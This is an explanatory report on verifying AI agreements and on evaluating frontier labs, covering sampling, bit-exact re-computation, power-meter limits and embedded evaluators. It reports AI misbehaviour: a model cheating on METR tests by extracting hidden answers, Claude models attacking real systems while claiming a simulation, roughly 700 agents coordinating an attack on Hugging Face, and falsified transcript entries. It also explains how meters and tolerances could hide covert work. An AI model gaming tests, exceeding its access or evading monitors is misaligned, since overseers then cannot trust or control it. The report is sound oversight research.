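| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Under this formula, the chance of detection does not depend on the total number of records, which is why the sealed room can be so small. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,000 of them, or about one in 6 million, still gives a 95 per cent chance of detection.

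Sampling is much better at catching misuse on an industrial scale than at catching a few dangerous requests. In that fleet, a violation rate of one request in 1,000 would mean 17 million forbidden requests a day. A prover that made only 1,700 a day, or one in 10 million, would have about a 10 per cent chance of being caught over a year of daily checks. The chance of detection grows if the misuse continues. A violation rate of one in 10,000 has a 26 per cent chance of detection on the first day and about 95 per cent after ten days.

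All of this assumes that the records are complete. Sampling cannot find hidden work that never passed through a tap. The calculation also assumes that the check flags every forbidden record it is given. If it flags only half, the verifier needs 6,000 samples instead of 3,000.

### Deterring a cheat who wants to stay hidden

A 5 per cent chance of missing a violation would be unacceptable to someone guarding a vault, where a single theft is too many. Cankaya instead assumes a "covert adversary", an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, and is deterred when

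chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a country would gain 10 units by cheating. If the chance of detection is 95 per cent, a penalty of 11 units is enough to deter it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed 100 units. Better verification technology therefore allows an agreement to work with milder penalties. Several imperfect checks can also deter a country that would have to evade all of them every time it cheated.

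The model is reasonable for states that want to remain in an agreement. It is much less reassuring if a country believes that secret AI development will soon give it a decisive advantage, since no penalty may then be large enough or come soon enough to deter it. One commenter on Cankaya's draft raised another exception, an AI system that schemes against its own developer. Such a system may not care about being caught later, so the threat of a penalty would not restrain it.

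### When identical runs give different results

Re-running a computation is a useful check only if an honest repeat gives the same answer. Repeats on AI chips often don't seem to, because the chips round numbers as they go and the order of the additions affects the rounding. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. The differences are tiny, but one of them can occasionally change the next word of an answer, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

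The verifier could tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) turns this into a statistical test of whether the discrepancies look like harmless rounding or like the work of a different model, a less precise version of the model or different settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes a similar approach for commercial customers who want to check that an AI company did the work they paid for. Between rival states, however, any tolerance leaves room to hide information in the answers. Each word can hide very little, but large clusters produce a great many words. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

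An exact repeat would be safer. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that common inference software usually gives the same result under the same conditions. The prover therefore has to record those conditions, including the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests in each batch. Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip down to the last bit, without needing the same chip. This makes rounding errors useful as evidence, because a prover that lied about its hardware or software would have the wrong errors.

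The program is a slow proof of concept. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating AI chips in software multiplies the cost about 10,000 times, so it would be practical only on a very small scale. Random sampling keeps the scale small, but nobody has shown how this would work for a frontier model. The alternative is to re-run the work on an untrusted chip of the same type and withhold the recorded answer from it, as described above.

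A commenter on the working paper objected that exact repetition would force companies to freeze all their software, and that serious work would move to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that DeepSeek already runs its V4 model in a fully repeatable way, apparently for its own technical reasons. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. That seems to be where the problem now stands.

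### False alarms

Some checks will fail at honest data centres because of software bugs, broken parts or cosmic rays that flip bits in memory. If this happens once in 1,000 checks, a verifier that samples 3,000 records a day will get three false alarms a day on average. A prover that broke the rules in 1 request in 1,000 would cause the same number of real alarms. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every alarm as cheating, but if the verifier gets used to ignoring alarms, the prover can cheat without being caught.

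Repeating a failed check would show whether the fault was in the sealed room, but not whether it was in the original computation. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand so that they learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on a procedure that ends in a clear finding of error or malice, but the working paper does not include such a procedure. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, from requests for clarification, to more intrusive inspections of one site, to a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

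The problem is more serious for some rules than for others. There is a definite answer to whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation was part of an influence campaign takes judgement, which Cankaya would leave to AI inspectors inside the sealed room. Several commenters doubted that this would work because they thought the inspectors would flag too many innocent conversations. The commenters are probably right for now, and negotiators would do better to begin with rules about which models may run than rules about what people may use them for.

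### Other ways to check the same claims

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved software, prevents the machine's owner from reading the data inside, and attests to what it ran. The chip itself would then replace the taps and the sealed room. This is the most mature alternative, and Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions. UK AISI has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

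*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the method is fast but requires trust in the chip's maker and in how it built the protection. A bank renting computers from a cloud company may well accept this. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American chip, and an American inspector would worry that China had found a way to break it. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair hardware flaws after selling the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

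Limiting the speed of connections between chips would reveal much less about the prover's work. If connections between small groups of chips were slow enough, the prover could still serve its customers but would struggle to train a large model. According to Cankaya and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart explored in 2024 how outside networking equipment might enforce such limits.

Link limits work only while large-scale training needs fast connections, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may let developers combine small clusters for large runs. Link limits also don't prevent forbidden uses of a finished model. They are still a proposal, but they are attractive for a simple ban on large-scale training because the verifier would not have to see any of the prover's data.

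Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic method for showing that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The verifier would have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the hardware.

The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Sampling makes this more feasible. One chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce the 3,000 needed for the 95 per cent calculation. Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times larger to take about ten times as much computation, which would require 280 chips out of a fleet of 200,000. That estimate extends a trend well beyond the models on which anyone has tested it.

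Current proofs also work with whole numbers and do not reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, and most systems reveal the model's architecture. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) mentions that researchers reported this year that a "hollow" model could pass some of these proofs with little computation. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a plan B that could replace the sealed room if they mature. Even then, the verifier would need taps or something similar, because a proof covers only the work that the prover declares.

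### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues argue that states should not rely on any single method. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it could reveal cheating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Untrusted suppliers and a poor security record |
| Network taps | Traffic does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
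| Analogue sensors | Power use or other readings do not match the declared work | Imprecise, and needs re-running as well |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Employees contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

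For this overview, Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts in fields from computer security to international relations, and looked for ways to defeat each method. They covered only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. RAND, the American research organisation where several of them worked, published the overview as a working paper without formal peer review.

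The overview offers a plausible answer to every practical difficulty it identifies and concludes that states could eventually verify such rules with confidence. It adds that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until there has been substantial research and testing. The overview is therefore good evidence that no known obstacle rules out verification, though it doesn't show that the methods work.

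The layers that depend on people could be ready much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, any of whom might disclose what they know. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this source of evidence will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. These three layers are counted separately among the six, but they are not fully independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat all of them.

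A second large study, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, appeared in the same month, July 2025. It proposed "digital perimeters" that commit a data centre to a record of its traffic, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues built on in their design for the tap. The Oxford report also discussed how human auditors could examine secret material. As Baker and colleagues describe it, one option is for volunteers to accept physical isolation so that they cannot pass on what they learn.

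### How much work a power meter can miss

Baker has since helped to test one of the six layers. A meter on the power cable is cheap, and the prover cannot tamper with it as easily as with software on the chip. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier might hope to calculate how much work the chips did. The meter measures only the total:

energy = declared work + hidden work + overhead

This is difficult because the energy for one operation depends on the numbers that the chip is multiplying, the format in which it stores them and the voltage, all of which the prover controls. If the declared work could legitimately have used anywhere between 70 and 100 units of energy, a prover that did it with 70 can use the other 30 for hidden work. The maximum number of hidden operations is the sum of this spare energy and any slack in the overhead, divided by the lowest energy that a hidden operation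 can use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule they designed to evade the meter did hide at least 41 per cent. The upper bound fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could also re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, with the strictest limits on the prover.

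A power meter is therefore weak evidence on its own but fairly good evidence when combined with re-computation. Whether 5.9 per cent is low enough depends on the agreement. If the same share applied to the cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example, the prover could hide about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month, which is more than MIRI's draft agreement would allow for an entire training run.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

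Taps, meters and proofs don't help at a site the verifier doesn't know about. When commenters raised this problem, Cankaya agreed that it was very important but left it outside the design, and thought its solutions were more political than technological. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, which would build on the location checks described above, and using whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find what the tracking misses.

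The objection limits what the retrofit design can achieve on its own. Better monitoring of declared data centres gives a cheat more reason to build a secret one. Verification of chip use is therefore only as useful as the count of chips it relies on, and that count is still poor. However, a secret site needs chips, power, construction workers and engineers, and each of these gives the other side another chance to notice it.

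### How much doubt an agreement can bear

No combination of these methods will eliminate the chance of undetected cheating, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. They faced the same decision in early 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to inspect some suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered up to three.

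The Americans had earlier asked for as many as 20 inspections, and better seismology had helped bring the number down. But no seismologist could show that seven inspections were enough and three were not. That depended on how much the Americans feared missing a test and how much the Soviets feared that the inspectors would be spies. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory, and left underground testing legal.

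Negotiators on AI would face similar choices. Engineers can tell them that 3,000 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching one kind of violation, or that a certain arrangement of meters leaves 5.9 per cent of a cluster's capacity in doubt. Further research may improve both figures, but governments would still have to make a political judgement about whether to rely on them for their security. As with the 1963 treaty, an agreement may end up covering only what each side can check without inspections on the other's territory.

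## Evaluations, audits and the access they need

A government that knows which models a company trains and runs still has to find out whether those models are dangerous and whether the company handles them carefully. Evaluations and audits can help, but their quality is limited by the evidence outsiders get to see.

### What makes an evaluation fit to support a decision

An evaluation is valid if its score reflects what the decision it informs depends on. The ExploitGym benchmark, for example, tests whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If the true share is 35 per cent, a flawless and honest model would score 65 per cent, and a score of 80 per cent would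 be evidence of cheating.

A reliable evaluation gives about the same result when someone repeats it, but chance by itself limits how closely the results can match. If a model passes half of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way (at the usual 95 per cent level), and halving that margin takes 400 tasks in total. The extra tasks can be expensive. To establish that a task takes a skilled person a day, someone has to pay such a person to do it, and 300 more tasks of that length would occupy one person for over a year.

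Other teams should also be able to reproduce an evaluation's results, for which they need the tasks, the scoring rules, the exact model version and the software around it. But once the tasks are public, developers may train on them, even by accident, which makes later scores less informative. Reuel and Bucknall list protecting the integrity of test data among their open problems. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

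A developer deciding whether to retrain a model can often rely on a rough evaluation result, because it can repeat the test. A regulator that delays a release has to defend its decision against a company that knows the model far better, so it needs a result that withstands scrutiny by the company's engineers.

### One model with three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long the model can keep running. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

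METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results without that rule.

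| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model tries a day-long task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so whether this model's horizon is shorter or longer than a day depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left on several informative long tasks, so the interval stretched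 to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. A firm that wants a model to do programming work should count it as failure, because the firm needs the work done. An official worried about hacking should be more hesitant, because a model that breaks into its own test has demonstrated a skill, even if not the one the task was meant to measure. Even the 11.3-hour estimate may be too high, since METR can count only the cheating it detects as failure.

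METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion is reasonable, but it rested on METR's judgement and partly on OpenAI's own figures. A regulator with a legal threshold of, say, 40 hours would have had no reliable number to compare with it.

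### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes it harder to measure how the model tends to behave. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.

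METR also noticed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't report how often it occurred. The most informative figures from 2026 are about what models did after concluding that a setting was unreal. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

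Anthropic then built a simulated copy of that incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about the 30 per cent figure, which is weak evidence of how often these models would do the same on a real network.

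A model's awareness of being tested can thus make a test too reassuring or too alarming. Engineers can make tests more realistic, but in this case a better method was to alter the evidence and observe how the model responded. Anthropic re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the original record, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that its stated belief in a simulation did not explain its actions. Anthropic had earlier said publicly that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it should not have relied on the models' own statements.

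### What each level of access can establish

Such an experiment requires the record of the incident and the ability to run the model that caused it. Most outside evaluators have had much less access than this.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model can do something, or refused the requests tried | Whether other requests would reveal more |
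| Fine-tuning | How cheaply someone could remove the safeguards; whether training brings out a hidden ability | Whether a more skilled team would get further |
| Model internals | Whether internal activity fits what the model writes | How to interpret the patterns, which is still disputed |
| Training records and staff | When a behaviour appeared, and how the company responded | Whether the records and answers are complete |

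Some kinds of query access are more useful to evaluators than others. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one, along with the raw chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works towards an answer. An evaluator who sees only the final answers may miss a plan to cheat that is explicit in the chain of thought.

Fine-tuning helps evaluators test a model that may be underperforming on purpose. If a handful of training examples greatly raises its score on a dangerous task, the model probably had most of the ability already. Evaluators can also use fine-tuning access to test what a thief could do with stolen weights.

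Researchers can investigate a model further if they have access to its internals, but the results are often tentative. Anthropic had complete access to Claude Mythos 5, yet its analyses only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

Evaluators can learn about the company itself only from its records and staff. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies also gave access to their most capable internal models. These sources do not always settle a question. Anthropic searched its own training data for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

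Developers have let outsiders test early versions of their models for years. OpenAI says it has supported this since the launch of GPT-4. But the tests often covered only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Querying the finished model would not reveal, for example, that a monitor had been switched off months earlier.

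### Access that keeps the data private

A company may accept that outsiders need its records but not want to hand over copies. With privacy-preserving access, the evaluator writes a program, the company's computers run it on the records or the model, and the evaluator receives only an agreed result. OpenSAFELY does this for patients' records, and the UK AISI pilot mentioned above used protected processors to do it for AI safety tests. A protected processor can also hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, so the developer cannot train on them.

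Running a model in fully encrypted form gives the strongest protection, but it is so slow that a long test of a frontier model would be impractical. Protected processors are much faster, though both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

Protecting privacy can also make an auditor's results less accurate. If an auditor asks how many of a million conversations contained advice on building a weapon, the system can add random noise to the count so that no one can work out whether a particular conversation is in the data. This technique is called differential privacy. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and for a simple count the noise has an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the answer is typically off by about 10. An error of that size matters little when the true count is 5,000, but it would hide a true count of 3, and those three conversations may be what the auditor most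 needs to know about. Each further question also weakens the protection, so the company has to limit how many the auditor may ask.

The least obvious drawback of privacy-preserving access is that evaluators who cannot browse the records have to know in advance what to look for. Such access therefore suits routine checks better than investigations of something unexpected. For those investigations, evaluators have so far read the records at the company's offices.

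### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation, coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. At the end of the month, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They had planned to stay two days but worked there for six, over three visits.

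METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps this could leave, and OpenAI later provided nearly 1,200 from a simpler and broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts that had produced them. From this check it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the messages, which it could not have done with the original files alone.

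METR used this evidence to establish which models had taken part, the order of events and much of the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident, so METR could not query it or run the kind of experiment on it that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI and METR had also agreed on seven questions and ruled out all others, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI chose the dates as well, which left out a later compromise of its own infrastructure. The report is therefore good evidence of what happened on those dates but little evidence of whether it could happen again, which a regulator would probably care about more.

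Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so METR relied on AI agents to read them. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, one of which left a lot of data out of a draft chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents doing its analysis had lied to it. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though METR found only small and obvious ones.

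METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It admits that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them back.

### The September pledges and what followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that called for outside auditors or evaluators.

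Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

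Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators at Anthropic. In the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

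Outside scrutiny had already proved useful at Anthropic. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's separate investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, the company found a set that its own search had missed, including one that revealed the fourth incident. METR had not yet analysed anything, but Anthropic had looked again because it needed to hand over complete records.

Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator is more questionable. The two companies already run a joint business group, and an open letter from a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

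In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews, regardless of what their contracts allow.

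On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, another evaluator, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
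- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The terms for Apollo Research support his argument, because they impose restrictions that ordinary employees don't work under. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo Research's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and it can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. It cannot publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

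Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Testing agreed claims lets readers see exactly what the evaluator checked, but risks about which the developer has claimed nothing may go unexamined. METR's assessment at OpenAI leaves more room to find unexpected problems, because METR will set its own priorities within the selected training run.

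### Trade secrets, security and the replies

Developers limit access mainly for security and commercial confidentiality. Anthropic points out that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Each person with access to unreleased models is also another target for thieves. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has to consider what might reach its rival. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

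METR considers it reasonable for developers to check evaluators' reports for confidential details, and says that OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Redaction is hardest to accept when it removes evidence, as it can when a company withholds details of a model's training that are valuable to competitors but may also explain the model's misbehaviour. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted some of the context on how the main model was trained and used. Its agreement with Apollo Research forbids redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, and lets the evaluators explain how any redaction affects their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*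 (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They make it harder to pass off an incomplete report as complete, although the evidence is still missing. Anthropic's predefined categories seem an even better safeguard, because a company cannot easily widen them after seeing the findings.

Even with unlimited access, evaluators would have too much material to review. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic's own search for further incidents supports his point. It covered about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to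 review. Six people spending a minute on each of those 9.2 million would need nearly 13 years of full-time work. Hiring more evaluators would help with interviews and judgement, but AI models would still do most of the reading, and the evaluators would have to test those models too.

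## Technical standards that turn legal duties into tests

An evaluator with full access to a company's models and records still needs a criterion for deciding whether the company has passed. Laws rarely supply one. They use words such as "appropriate" or "robust", which someone has to turn into a procedure that an engineer can carry out. Reuel and Bucknall call this step operationalization.

### From a principle to a pass mark

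Suppose a benefits office wants an AI system to screen applications. The principle might be that nobody should lose money they are owed because of a machine's mistake. The legal duty is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard could make this precise by requiring that the system reject fewer than 1 per cent of eligible applicants. Testers then give the system 300 applications from eligible people, and it passes if it rejects none of them.

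The number 300 comes from the formula used earlier for sampling a data centre's records. If the system's true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A system with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians say that a pass supports a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This does not mean that a system that passes is 95 per cent likely to be good enough, because that likelihood also depends on how good such systems usually are. The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests.

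This test can fail good systems. A system that wrongly rejects only 1 eligible applicant in 1,000 is ten times better than the standard requires, but it has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 300 test cases. A fairer test would use 1,000 cases and allow up to four mistakes. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate would then pass about 3 per cent of the time, while one with a 0.1 per cent failure rate would almost always pass.

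The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real cases. If testers write 30 applications and submit each one ten times, and the system treats the copies alike, they have in effect run only 30 tests, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Developers could also retake the full set of tests until they pass. One whose system fails 1 per cent of the time has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, so the standard has to make developers report every attempt.

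Some choices in this chain need a statistician, but others need someone with the authority to decide how much harm is acceptable.

| Choice | In the example | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Whether a needless request for documents, which delays payment, counts as a rejection | Mainly political |
| The acceptable failure rate | 1 per cent | Political |
| Whether the limit applies to each group | One limit for everyone | Political |
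| The confidence level | 95 per cent | Both |
| The number of tests | 300 | Technical, once the rate and confidence are fixed |
| How to choose the test cases | At random from recent applications | Mainly technical |

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, an office with 200,000 eligible applicants a year would wrongly reject 2,000 of them. A statistician can calculate that figure but has no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. A system can also meet the standard overall while failing one group much more often. If disabled people make up 5 per cent of eligible applicants, and the system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them and nobody else, its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent. Applying the 1 per cent limit separately to each of ten groups would prevent this but would take about 3,000 tests.

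The choice of confidence level is partly political because it determines how the burden of uncertainty is split between the developer and the applicants. Raising the level to 99 per cent takes 459 tests instead of about 300. The developer pays for the extra tests, and the applicants benefit from them.

### How a European standard gets its legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission described how this works in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

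The Commission begins by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It sent its first request on AI in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and an amended one in 2025. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, but they cannot vote and do not draft. Each finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

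Next, the Commission reviews the standard against a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. When the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

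Publishing a standard creates a "presumption of conformity". Under *Article 40*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, regulators must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the 300-test standard existed and had been published, the benefits system's provider could show a regulator its results instead of arguing about what "appropriate" means. Providers can choose another method, but then they have to prove that it is good enough. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so passing an accuracy test would not establish that the system was secure.

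Parliament or a member state can formally object to a published standard, and the Commission can then withdraw it. If the standards bodies deliver inadequate standards, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", though in February it had no plans to do so.

### One finished standard and several late ones

The first standard to complete this route was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, including documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*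 (2026) explains. A provider can therefore show that its procedures are orderly, but it does not yet have an equivalent way to show that its system is accurate.

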